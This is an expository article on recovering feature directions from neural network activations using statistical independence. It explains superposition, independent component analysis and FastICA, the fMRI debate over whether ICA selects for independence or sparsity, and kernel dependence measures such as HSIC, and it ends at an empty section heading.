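# Finding feature directions in neural activations by statistical independence

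## What does it mean to look for independent directions in a network's activations?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. This list is the network's *activation* at that point. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, has one activation at each layer for every position in the text, typically with hundreds or thousands of entries. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, want to know what an activation represents, such as that the text is in French or that the sentence is a question. A property of the input that the network represents is a *feature*, and its strength varies from input to input. Much of the field assumes that each feature has its own direction, a fixed vector that the network adds to the activation in proportion to the feature's strength.

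Feature directions are not labeled, so a researcher studying recorded activations needs a criterion for choosing among infinitely many candidates. One such criterion is statistical independence, which comes from signal processing, where engineers use it to separate the voices in a recording of several people talking at once. Researchers who apply it to a network are guessing that separate features, like separate speakers, vary independently of each other.

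### Features as directions

Write x for the activation, a column of d numbers, and s₁, …, sₙ for the strengths of n features. The linear model is then

x = Ws = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ,

where column wᵢ of the matrix W is the *feature direction* of feature i. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the model in much this form. They pointed out that only the last step has to be linear. Whether a text describes a decisive victory may be a very complicated function of its words, but once the network has computed the answer, it stores it by simple addition. The researcher sees many samples of x and knows neither W nor s.

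A very small case shows most of what matters. Let the two features be fair coins, so that s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and neither toss affects the other. A network with two neurons (a neuron is a single entry in the list) stores them as

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

The feature direction of s₁ is (1, 1)/√2 and that of s₂ is (1, −1)/√2. Neither neuron corresponds to a single coin, since y₁ is nonzero exactly when the coins agree and y₂ is nonzero exactly when they disagree.

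To recover a coin, one projects the activation onto a suitable vector to get a number called a *read-out*. Projecting (y₁, y₂) onto (1, 1)/√2 returns s₁ exactly. This vector is also the feature's direction, but only because the two feature directions are perpendicular. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the general case with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. Suppose cat has the direction (1, 0) and happy has (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat-strength c and happy-strength h then produces the activation (c + 0.6h, 0.8h). Projecting this onto cat's own direction gives c + 0.6h, which overstates the cat-strength of every happy text. Projecting onto (1, −0.75) gives c exactly, because that vector is perpendicular to the happy direction. So the vector used for a good read-out must be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions,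 but the feature directions need not be perpendicular to each other. For this reason, Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, distinguish a "reading map" from a "writing map", and use the writing map to change what a model does.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version: language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers they add together in a spiral. Many features support the weak version, including sentiment and the latitude of cities, but Lee and colleagues object that it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. It seems reasonable to treat x = Ws as a good approximation for many features, but a method based on this linear model will split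 a circular feature into separate directions.

### Why not read the neurons one by one?

Researchers look for feature directions because many neurons mix several features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) studied a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and compared 50 random neurons with 50 directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large dictionary). The neurons were significantly harder to interpret and typically became active in several unrelated contexts.

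For some activations, there is little reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues argue this for word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent single words. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the next layer's weights are adjusted to undo this with M⁻¹, the model behaves exactly as before. Yet every coordinate now means something different, so the original coordinates cannot have been special. The same argument holds, at least roughly, for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. The argument fails inside the MLP layers, because there the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role.

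Recent work has found these MLP neurons more useful for interpretation than the older consensus held. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons almost completely account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. This explanation is as compact as the one they got from sparse autoencoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 learned dictionaries for MLP layers and found that entries matching a single neuron make up roughly half of all the activity in late layers. They suggest that findings disagree because a neuron's strongest responses are about as easy to interpret as those of a learned direction, while the mixing shows up across its whole range. These results weaken the case against neurons in late MLP layers, but barely affect it for early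 layers, where such matches are scarce, or for the residual stream.

### More features than dimensions

In the coin example, neurons mix features because the feature directions do not line up with the neurons, even though there are enough dimensions for both features. Neurons can also mix features when a network stores more features than the activation has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular. The idea of superposition predates 2022, but that year Elhage and colleagues showed it happening in a trained network whose true features they knew.

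In the notation above, their toy model compresses n feature strengths into m < n numbers, x = Ws, and then estimates the original strengths as ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a vector of learned offsets. Each synthetic strength was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. In the basic experiments, each feature varied independently of the rest. When the features were always active, a network with five features and two dimensions represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When five equally important features were each active only 5% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

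An example with two features in one dimension shows why it matters that features are rarely active. Suppose the feature directions are +1 and −1, so that the activation is x = s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the features' strengths, and we estimate these strengths as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If s₁ = 0.7 and s₂ = 0, both estimates are right. If s₂ is 0.5 instead, then x = 0.2 and the estimates are 0.2 and 0, which are both wrong. But if each feature is independently active one time in twenty, both are active only one time in 400, so the network can represent two features in one dimension with only occasional errors. Elhage and colleagues note that without a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

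Which methods make sense depends on whether real networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions, d. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, group methods by how many features they assume. If there are at most d, one can look for a small set of vectors that reconstructs all the activations, as principal component analysis does by picking the directions of greatest variance. One group studying the chess program AlphaZero used a related technique to describe 256-dimensional activations with 36 features. If there are more than d, many combinations of features could give the same activation, so choosing between them takes a further assumption. The usual one is sparsity, which means that only a few features are active on any one input. Hänni and colleagues left open which case is true and proposed experiments to decide it. Garg and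 colleagues think superposition is probably necessary, given how many concepts a model needs to write text. Unmixing by independence, in its basic form, belongs with the methods that assume at most d features, because it requires a square, invertible matrix W.

### Uncorrelated is not independent

Two quantities are *uncorrelated* when the average of their product equals the product of their averages. They are *independent* when knowing one does not change the distribution of the other, or equivalently when every joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. Independent quantities are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent, as in the coin example. The four outcomes below are equally likely.

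| s₁ | s₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | √2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 |
| −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

The product y₁y₂ is zero in every row, and y₁ and y₂ each average zero, so the two are uncorrelated. But they are not independent, because y₂ is always zero when y₁ is nonzero. For example, learning that y₁ = √2 raises the probability that y₂ = 0 from 1/2 to 1.

*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) makes this argument with the same four points at a different scale. It also gives a form of the definition that shows what correlation misses. If y₁ and y₂ are independent, then for any functions f and g, the average of f(y₁)g(y₂) equals the average of f(y₁) times the average of g(y₂). Zero correlation guarantees this only when f and g leave the values unchanged. The equation fails for these four points when f and g square the values, because the average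 of y₁²y₂² is 0 while the averages of y₁² and y₂² are both 1.

Independence is useful for finding directions because it is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Rotating the coins by any angle θ gives u₁ = s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ and u₂ = −s₁sin θ + s₂cos θ. These are uncorrelated with variance 1 for every θ, so principal component analysis, which uses only variance and correlation, cannot single out an angle. But the average of u₁²u₂² is cos²(2θ), and independence requires it to be 1. This is true only when θ is a multiple of 90°, where the rotation just swaps the coins or flips their signs. Someone who sees only the mixtures can therefore recover the coins, up to order and sign, by assuming that the sources are independent.

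### Do features vary independently?

The method depends on the assumption that features are statistically independent. This is an old idea in machine learning. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of how networks form useful descriptions of data, holds that the different factors behind the data tend to change independently of each other. For example, a French text can be about tennis or tax law, and can be polite or rude, so language, topic and tone seem somewhat independent. The assumption doesn't need to hold exactly, as Hyvärinen and Oja note about the recorded voices.

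But French text also contains French words and names. Suppose one passage in twenty is French and one in twenty mentions a French name. If the two were independent, both would be true of one passage in 400, and any real collection of text will have far more. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, find such dependence in ordinary encyclopedia text, where "December" tends to appear with "Christmas" and the months have a cyclic pattern of correlations. Elhage and colleagues expected the same in images, where fur, ears and eyes appear together.

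Dependence between features can lead a method to choose the wrong directions. Suppose the coins are loaded so that they agree three times in four, while each still lands heads half the time. Now s₁ and s₂ have a correlation of 0.5, but the mixtures y₁ and y₂ remain exactly uncorrelated. A method that requires uncorrelated coordinates, as many versions of independent component analysis do, has to reject the true features, while the mixtures pass its test. No pair of directions gives fully independent coordinates, so the method can only return the pair that comes closest by its own measure. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a family of generative models that assume independent factors. When the true factors are correlated, these models fit the data best by mixing them. If the coins always agreed, the activations would lie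 on a single line and contain no evidence of two separate directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the same point about sparse dictionaries, which cannot separate features that always occur together.

How strongly features depend on each other, and in what way, affects each of the three main methods of looking for feature directions differently. Unmixing by independence, chiefly through independent component analysis, is a search for a linear change of coordinates that makes the read-outs as independent as possible. Sparse dictionaries, of which the sparse autoencoder is the standard example, allow far more directions than dimensions but use only a few to reconstruct each activation. The third method starts with examples labelled by concept, such as French or not French, and fits a vector that separates the two groups. It can work even when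 French words and French names occur together, but it finds only concepts that somebody thought to label.

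## How does independent component analysis unmix signals?

One can recover two fair coins from their mixtures by rotating the axes until the two read-outs are independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) does the same in any number of dimensions. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined it as a search for the linear transformation of a vector that makes its components as independent as possible. ICA extends principal component analysis, which can only return perpendicular directions.

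For a neural network, ICA takes a collection of recorded activations x and estimates the matrix W in x = Ws. The dot product of each row of W⁻¹ with x gives the strength of one feature. Most algorithms center the data, whiten it, and then search for a rotation.

### Centering and whitening

Centering subtracts the average activation, so that every coordinate averages zero. Whitening then stretches and squeezes the data until it has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. For example, the earlier "cat" and "happy" features, which produce the activation (c + 0.6h, 0.8h), have directions about 53° apart. If the strengths c and h are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, the activations vary most along (2, 1)/√5, with variance 1.6, and least along (1, −2)/√5, with variance 0.4. Whitening takes the coordinates along these two directions and divides them by √1.6 and √0.4. In the new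 coordinates, the cat direction is (1, 1)/√2 and the happy direction is (1, −1)/√2. The two directions are now perpendicular, and the problem is the same as the one with the coins.

In general, whitening reduces the problem to finding a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Let the columns of E be the principal directions of the data and let the diagonal matrix D hold the variances along them. The whitened activation is x̃ = D^(−1/2)Eᵀx, and its mixing matrix is W̃ = D^(−1/2)EᵀW. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance matrix of x̃ is W̃W̃ᵀ. Whitening makes this the identity matrix, so the columns of W̃ must be perpendicular and have length 1. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that, for an activation with d entries, this roughly halves the number of unknowns, from d² to d(d − 1)/2. When d is 1,000, the number falls from 1,000,000 to 499,500.

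### Why correlations cannot fix the rotation

As with the coins, whitened data stays uncorrelated under any rotation R, because RIRᵀ = I, so its correlations can't determine the remaining rotation. *Blind Source Separation* (Kofidis, 2001) describes a solution for signals that are ordered in time. If each source has a different correlation with its own past at some delay, the correlations between the data and a delayed copy determine the rotation. Standard ICA ignores the order of the samples and uses the shape of their distribution instead.

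Independent component analysis cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another, however much data it has. Two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 have the joint density exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)/2π, which depends only on the distance from the origin. The distribution therefore looks the same after every rotation, and the rotated coordinates are also independent, so nothing in the data distinguishes the original axes. The four equally likely outcomes of two fair coins, by contrast, form the corners of a square, whose orientation is visible in the data.

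Gaussians are the only distributions with this problem. This follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which G. Darmois and V. Skitovich published independently in 1953. Take mutually independent quantities u₁, …, u_N and form two weighted sums of them,

v₁ = a₁u₁ + … + a_N u_N and v₂ = b₁u₁ + … + b_N u_N.

If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every uᵢ that appears in both sums, with aᵢ and bᵢ both nonzero, is either Gaussian or constant. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, outline the proof. It uses the logarithm of each quantity's characteristic function, which is a transform of its distribution. Independence turns products of characteristic functions into sums of logarithms, which gives

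ψ₁(ω₁) + ψ₂(ω₂) = φ₁(a₁ω₁ + b₁ω₂) + … + φ_N(a_Nω₁ + b_Nω₂).

The left side has no terms that combine ω₁ with ω₂, so all such terms on the right must cancel. When the uᵢ appear in both sums, these terms can cancel only if each φᵢ is a polynomial, which requires uᵢ to be Gaussian or constant.

Comon used this theorem to prove when ICA works. Suppose the sources are mutually independent, none is constant, at most one is Gaussian, and W is square and invertible. Then any full set of mutually independent linear read-outs must be the original sources, up to their order, sign and scale. With two sources, the read-outs after whitening are a rotation of the sources. Unless the angle is a multiple of 90°, both sources appear in both read-outs, so by the theorem the read-outs can be independent only if both sources are Gaussian. With more than two sources, the read-outs only need to be independent in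 pairs.

The data do not determine the order, sign or scale of the components. Doubling a feature's strength and halving the length of its direction vector gives exactly the same activations, so researchers usually set each component's variance to 1. Flipping the signs of both also leaves the activations unchanged, so positive values of a component could mean either "French" or "not French".

Hyvärinen and Oja note that when there are fewer sources than dimensions and Gaussian noise fills the remaining dimensions, one can still find the sources by looking for the non-Gaussian directions. Having too many sources is a more serious problem. Wang and Seigal (2024) stress in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that the "at most one Gaussian" condition determines identifiability only when sources do not outnumber observations. Comon's theorem therefore guarantees nothing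 for a network in superposition, which represents more features than it has dimensions.

### From independence to non-Gaussianity

An algorithm needs a number that measures how far a set of read-outs is from independence. The natural choice is mutual information, also known as total correlation when there are more than two quantities:

I(y₁, …, y_d) = H(y₁) + … + H(y_d) − H(y).

Here H is entropy, which is −∫f log f for a density f, and H(y) is the joint entropy of the read-outs. Mutual information is never negative and is zero only when the read-outs are independent.

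After whitening, every candidate y is a rotation of x̃, and rotations leave the joint entropy H(y) unchanged. Minimizing mutual information therefore means minimizing the sum of the separate entropies H(yᵢ). This avoids estimating the joint entropy, which would be infeasible in a thousand dimensions.

Among all distributions with variance 1, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. The *negentropy* of a read-out is the amount by which it falls short of this, J(yᵢ) = H(g) − H(yᵢ), where g is a Gaussian with the same variance. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for anything else. Substituting it into the formula above gives

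I(y₁, …, y_d) = C − [J(y₁) + … + J(y_d)],

where C = d·H(g) − H(x̃) is the same for every rotation. The most independent read-outs are therefore the ones that are, in total, the least Gaussian. This fits the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent quantities tend toward a Gaussian. Mixing sources usually makes them more Gaussian, so unmixing should make them less so.

The derivation relies on the read-outs being uncorrelated. Cardoso (2003), in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, calls this constraint "somewhat arbitrary" and does without it. Mutual information then splits into one term for correlation and one for non-Gaussianity, so a correlated pair of read-outs can be less dependent overall than an uncorrelated pair. For example, the loaded coins, which agree three times in four, share 0.19 bits of mutual information, while their uncorrelated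 mixtures y₁ and y₂ share 0.81 bits.

### How FastICA finds the rotation

Negentropy depends on the whole distribution and is hard to estimate, so practical algorithms use a simpler measure. One option is *excess kurtosis*, which for a read-out y with mean 0 and variance 1 is E[y⁴] − 3, where E is the average. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails, and negative for flat ones. For a fair coin with values ±1, s⁴ is always 1, so the excess kurtosis is −2.

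For independent sources, kurt(as₁ + bs₂) = a⁴kurt(s₁) + b⁴kurt(s₂). A read-out at an angle θ from the first coin therefore has excess kurtosis −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −1 at 45°. Direct calculation gives the same value, since the 45° mixture y is zero half the time and ±√2 otherwise, so y⁴ averages 2, and subtracting 3 gives −1. Rotating from the mixture toward either coin steadily lowers the excess kurtosis from −1 to −2, and an algorithm can follow this slope.

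Because kurtosis involves a fourth power, a few extreme samples can dominate it. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend maximizing

(E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²,

where ν is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and G is a function that grows slowly, such as log cosh y or −exp(−y²/2). Choosing G(y) = y⁴ gives the square of the excess kurtosis. This is the objective of FastICA, one of the most widely used ICA algorithms. It starts from a random vector w of length 1 and repeats the update

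w ← E[x̃ g(wᵀx̃)] − E[g′(wᵀx̃)] w,

rescaling w to length 1 each time. Here g is the derivative of G, and g′ is the derivative of g. To find all components together, FastICA updates all the vectors in parallel and then replaces the resulting matrix C with the orthogonal matrix (CCᵀ)^(−1/2)C, which keeps the read-outs uncorrelated.

In the coin example, the method converges within a few steps. If g(y) = y³ and w = (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the angle from the first coin's direction, the update gives −2(cos³θ, sin³θ). Each step therefore replaces tan θ with its cube. Starting from 30°, the angle falls to 10.9°, then 0.4°, then less than 0.0001°. The minus sign flips w at every step, which makes no difference. Only a start at exactly 45° gets stuck.

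Ablin, Cardoso and Gramfort (2017) show in *Faster ICA under orthogonal constraint* that FastICA's step size depends on an approximation that is accurate only when the components are independent. They compared FastICA with their own algorithm, Picard-O, which seeks the same solutions but learns the step size from the data. FastICA was slightly faster on 50 simulated independent sources. On real data (brain scans, electrical brain recordings and image patches), it slowed down severely, and Picard-O could be orders of magnitude faster. The same slowdown on activation data would suggest that the features are not independent.

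### Does ICA find independence or sparsity?

FastICA scores each read-out by its own distribution and never measures the dependence between read-outs, so its good results on real data could come from something other than independence. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that they come from sparsity.

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. ICA treats the scan as a sum of activity patterns, each with its own time course, and uses the voxels as samples. Researchers mostly used two algorithms, FastICA and InfoMax. Both worked well on fMRI, although there is no biological reason to expect activity patterns to be independent across voxels. InfoMax assumes that every source's distribution has a particular shape, which is heavy-tailed in the usual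 version.

Daubechies and colleagues tested FastICA and InfoMax on artificial patterns, where they could vary independence and sparsity. Each of two patterns was a grid of 100 × 100 points with an active rectangle. Values inside the rectangle scattered around 2 and values outside it around −1. One rectangle covered 15% of the grid and the other 20%, so the patterns were independent when the overlap covered 15% × 20% = 3% of the grid. Both algorithms failed on the independent patterns when the active values were tightly clustered, yet both succeeded when the rectangles were moved apart, which made the patterns dependent. A slower ICA algorithm that learns the shape of each source's distribution separated the independent patterns but not the dependent ones, as a method that seeks independence should. With smaller rectangles, covering 4% and 5% of the grid, FastICA and InfoMax succeeded at every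 overlap. With rectangles covering about half the grid, FastICA did best when the patterns were independent, and InfoMax worked only when there was almost no overlap.

They then ran a similar test on three people, who watched two flickering wedges, each covering a third of a disk. The wedges are independent within the disk when a third of each overlaps the other. The results were at best marginally better with this overlap than with none or a larger one. The researchers also varied how much of the brain they analyzed. Including more voxels made the same activity sparser and destroyed the independence, but usually improved the results.

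Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that changing the size of a rectangle also changes the shape of the source's distribution. For example, a simple on/off source that is on for a fraction p of the samples has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which is about 15 when p is 5%, zero when p is about 21%, and −2 when p is 50%. The rectangles are noisier than this, but their kurtosis also depends on their size, and the medium and large ones had excess kurtosis close to zero and two-peaked distributions. FastICA relied on kurtosis in these tests, so it had almost no information for separating them, and InfoMax assumed the wrong distribution shape.

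To test this explanation, Calhoun and colleagues drew independent sources from the same distributions and mixed them with 100 random matrices. They added a version of InfoMax for flat distributions, as well as ICA-EBM, which handles both kinds of distribution. The table shows the average separation error, where 0 is perfect and values below 0.1 are good.

| Rectangles | Excess kurtosis | FastICA | InfoMax (heavy tails) | InfoMax (flat) | ICA-EBM |
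|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The two standard algorithms did best with the very large rectangles, which are active almost everywhere and so are the least sparse by the original definition. Calhoun and colleagues concluded that sparsity matters little. They also found a mistake in another example, in which Daubechies and colleagues had credited sparsity for the separation of two supposedly Gaussian sources. Each source took some of its values from a wide Gaussian and the rest from a narrow one, so its overall distribution was not Gaussian and had an excess kurtosis above 3.

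The reply explains convincingly why the algorithms failed on independent sources, but less convincingly why they succeed on dependent ones. All the sources in the new simulations were independent, so the simulations cannot show what happens when independence fails, and the reply hardly discusses the experiment with the wedges. The result for very large rectangles also depends on what counts as sparse. After centering, such a source stays near one value almost all the time and occasionally moves far from it, which is also a kind of sparsity. Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

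Both sets of results make sense if FastICA and InfoMax depend mainly on the shape of each source's distribution. When sources are independent and have the right shape, the algorithms find them, as the theory predicts. They also often find dependent sources with heavy tails, but can fail on independent sources that are close to Gaussian.

### What ICA output is evidence for

ICA returns a full set of directions for any data, whether or not it contains independent sources. Hyvärinen and Oja note that when the data is not a mixture of independent sources, ICA gives the same result as projection pursuit, an older technique that finds directions in which the data is non-Gaussian without assuming any sources. A heavy-tailed component that matches a recognizable concept may well be a real feature, but the match does not show that the component is independent of the others.

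When the true features aren't independent, different ICA criteria can also give different answers. With the loaded coins, y₁ and y₂ have the lowest mutual information of any uncorrelated pair. A different uncorrelated pair has the largest total kurtosis, ignoring signs, and each of its read-outs correlates at 0.97 with one of the true coins. Its mutual information is much higher, at 1.81 bits, because each read-out determines the other. Kurtosis gets closer to the true features than mutual information does in this example because it ignores dependence.

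For activations, it therefore makes sense to check the distribution of each component and to rerun ICA with a different function G. A claim that the components are independent needs a separate test on the read-outs, such as the average of u₁²u₂² used earlier for the coins. Components that pass this test can still be dependent in another way. Kernel versions of ICA directly minimize a measure of dependence that detects many forms at once.

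## How do kernel measures detect dependence, and can they choose directions?

The average of u₁²u₂² shows that the mixed coins are dependent, but it compares only one pair of functions, the squares. To test fully whether two read-outs u and v are independent, we would have to check that f(u) and g(v) have zero covariance (the average of their product minus the product of their averages) for every pair of bounded functions f and g. Kernel methods do this indirectly, by comparing how similar pairs of inputs are on one read-out with how similar they are on the other. The best-known kernel measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*.

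### Adding up covariances over many functions

A kernel k(a, b) is a score for how similar two values are. The Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2λ²),

is 1 when the values are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width λ. With a held fixed, it is a bump centered at a. Weighted sums of such bumps form a large family of smooth functions, which have lengths and angles just as ordinary vectors do. A function in this family is longer the more sharply it wiggles.

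Now take perpendicular functions of length 1 that together span the family, f₁, f₂, … for u and g₁, g₂, … for v. HSIC is the sum of the squares of all the covariances between fᵢ(u) and gⱼ(v). The sum usually has infinitely many terms, but it reduces to three averages of kernel values:

HSIC(u, v) = E[k(u, u′) l(v, v′)] + E[k(u, u′)] E[l(v, v′)] − 2E[k̄(u) l̄(v)].

Here k and l are the kernels for the two read-outs, and (u, v) and (u′, v′) come from two inputs drawn independently. The function k̄(u) is the average of k(u, u′) over u′ with u held fixed, and l̄(v) is defined the same way from l. HSIC is large when inputs that are similar on u also tend to be similar on v. If u and v are independent, the first two terms both equal E[k]E[l] and the third is −2E[k]E[l], so the total is zero. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics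 in hypothesis testing*, describe HSIC as a squared distance between the joint distribution of u and v and the one they would have if they were independent.

The mixed coins have four equally likely outcomes, in which y₁ and y₂ are each 0 or ±√2. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives 1 for equal values, e⁻¹ = 0.368 for values √2 apart, and e⁻⁴ = 0.018 for values 2√2 apart. The three terms of HSIC are then 0.3222, 0.3150 and −0.5998, which sum to 0.037. For the unmixed coins, the terms are 0.3222, 0.3222 and −0.6445, which sum to exactly zero before rounding.

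### Estimating HSIC from samples

With n recorded inputs, the standard estimate is

tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)².

K is an n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is k(uᵢ, uⱼ), the similarity of inputs i and j on the first read-out. L is the same table for the second read-out. HKH is the centered version of K, with its row and column averages removed. Here H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and here it equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two centered tables. Each table has n² entries, so large samples need approximations.

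For the coin mixtures, tr(KHLH) is 0.598. The four points are the whole distribution, so the right divisor is n² = 16, which gives 0.037 again. Dividing by (n − 1)² = 9 would give 0.066. With 10,000 samples, the two divisors differ by 0.02%.

The size of HSIC depends on the kernel and on how much each read-out varies. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *"Dependency Bottleneck" in Auto-encoding Architectures*, use a normalized version that runs from 0 to 1:

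tr(KHLH)/(‖HKH‖ ‖HLH‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. For the coin mixtures this is 0.38.

On a finite sample, the standard estimate is usually a little above zero even when the read-outs are independent. Shen, Jegelka and Gretton (2009), in *Fast Kernel-Based Independent Component Analysis*, note that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the random error, which shrinks as 1/√n. To test whether a small value indicates dependence, one can repeatedly shuffle the values of v among the inputs, which destroys any dependence, and recompute HSIC each time. The original value is evidence of dependence if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones.

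### Which kernels detect every kind of dependence?

HSIC detects only dependence that shows up in the functions its kernels provide. The kernel k(a, b) = ab provides only straight lines through the origin, so HSIC is the squared covariance, which is zero for the coin mixtures. A polynomial kernel provides polynomials up to a fixed degree, so HSIC can miss dependence that appears only at higher degrees.

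A kernel is *characteristic* if different distributions always have different average bumps. If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only when the read-outs are independent. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every width. *Kernel Independent Component Analysis* (Bach and Jordan, 2002) gives a short proof that a Gaussian kernel is enough to establish independence. The kernel's family of functions contains waves of every frequency under a broad Gaussian envelope. If all covariances between such functions of u and v are zero, they stay zero as the envelope widens, and in the limit only the waves are left. The joint characteristic function of u and v then factors into the product of their separate characteristic functions, which happens only if u and v are independent. *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* (Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues, 2005) proves the corresponding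 result for two related measures, using universal kernels, whose functions can approximate any continuous function.

HSIC can also measure dependence between vectors or non-numeric values such as words. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) computes HSIC between a language model's final-layer activation and the next token, the word or word fragment that follows. It uses a Gaussian kernel for activations and, for tokens, a kernel that is 1 if two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Further training to reduce this HSIC makes the model less able to reproduce memorized text, and the method works on models with up to 70 billion parameters. HSIC can therefore be computed on small batches of real activations, but the paper uses it to change the model, not to find feature directions.

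### On/off features

For a feature that is only ever on or off, kernels add nothing to correlation. If u is always 0 or 1, then any function of it is a straight line, f(u) = f(0) + (f(1) − f(0))u. The covariance of f(u) and g(v) is therefore always a multiple of the covariance of u and v, and the sum of squares becomes

HSIC(u, v) = D_k D_l cov(u, v)²,

where D_k = k(1, 1) + k(0, 0) − 2k(0, 1), and D_l is the same for the other kernel. In the normalized version D_k and D_l cancel, which leaves exactly the squared correlation.

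In the earlier example, one passage in twenty is in French and one in twenty mentions a French name. If half the passages with a French name are in French, the covariance is 1/40 − 1/400 = 0.0225 and each feature has variance 0.0475, so the correlation is 0.47 and normalized HSIC is 0.22, whatever the kernel. Unnormalized HSIC, with Gaussian kernels of width 1, is only 0.0003. Because unnormalized HSIC is small for rare features even when they are strongly related, the normalized version is safer for comparing pairs.

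For unmixed features, kernels can therefore improve on correlation only when strengths are graded, for example when one feature's strength varies more if another is active. Mixing on/off features can create dependence that correlation misses. The read-out y₁ takes three values although each coin has only two, and correlation does not detect the dependence between y₁ and y₂. A search for directions has to evaluate many such mixtures, so kernels can help even if every true feature is on/off.

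### Distance covariance

Statisticians developed a similar measure separately. Distance covariance, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced in 2007, replaces similarities with distances:

V²(u, v) = E[|u − u′| |v − v′|] + E|u − u′| E|v − v′| − 2E[ā(u) b̄(v)],

where ā(u) is the average distance from u to a second draw u′, and b̄(v) is the same for v. The formula has the same form as HSIC, and Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that it is HSIC with a particular kernel,

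k(a, b) = ½(|a| + |b| − |a − b|),

multiplied by 4. With this kernel, |a − b| = k(a, a) + k(b, b) − 2k(a, b). Substituting this into V² produces many terms, but those that depend on only one draw of a read-out cancel, as they do when centering a table. What remains is −2k times −2l, which gives the factor of 4. For the coin mixtures V² is 1 + 1.125 − 2 = 0.125, and HSIC with the distance kernel is 0.031.

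*The Exact Equivalence of Distance and Kernel Methods for Hypothesis Testing* (2018) shows that the match also holds in finite samples. With a suitably matched kernel, the unbiased versions of distance covariance and HSIC always give the same p-value in a permutation test, so distance covariance is not an independent check on an HSIC result. Its practical advantage is that it has no width to choose. It can be generalized by replacing |a − b| with |a − b|^q, where 0 < q ≤ 2. At q = 2 the kernel is ab, and the measure again detects only correlation. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that other values of q can make the test more sensitive than the usual q = 1.

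### From a measure to a search

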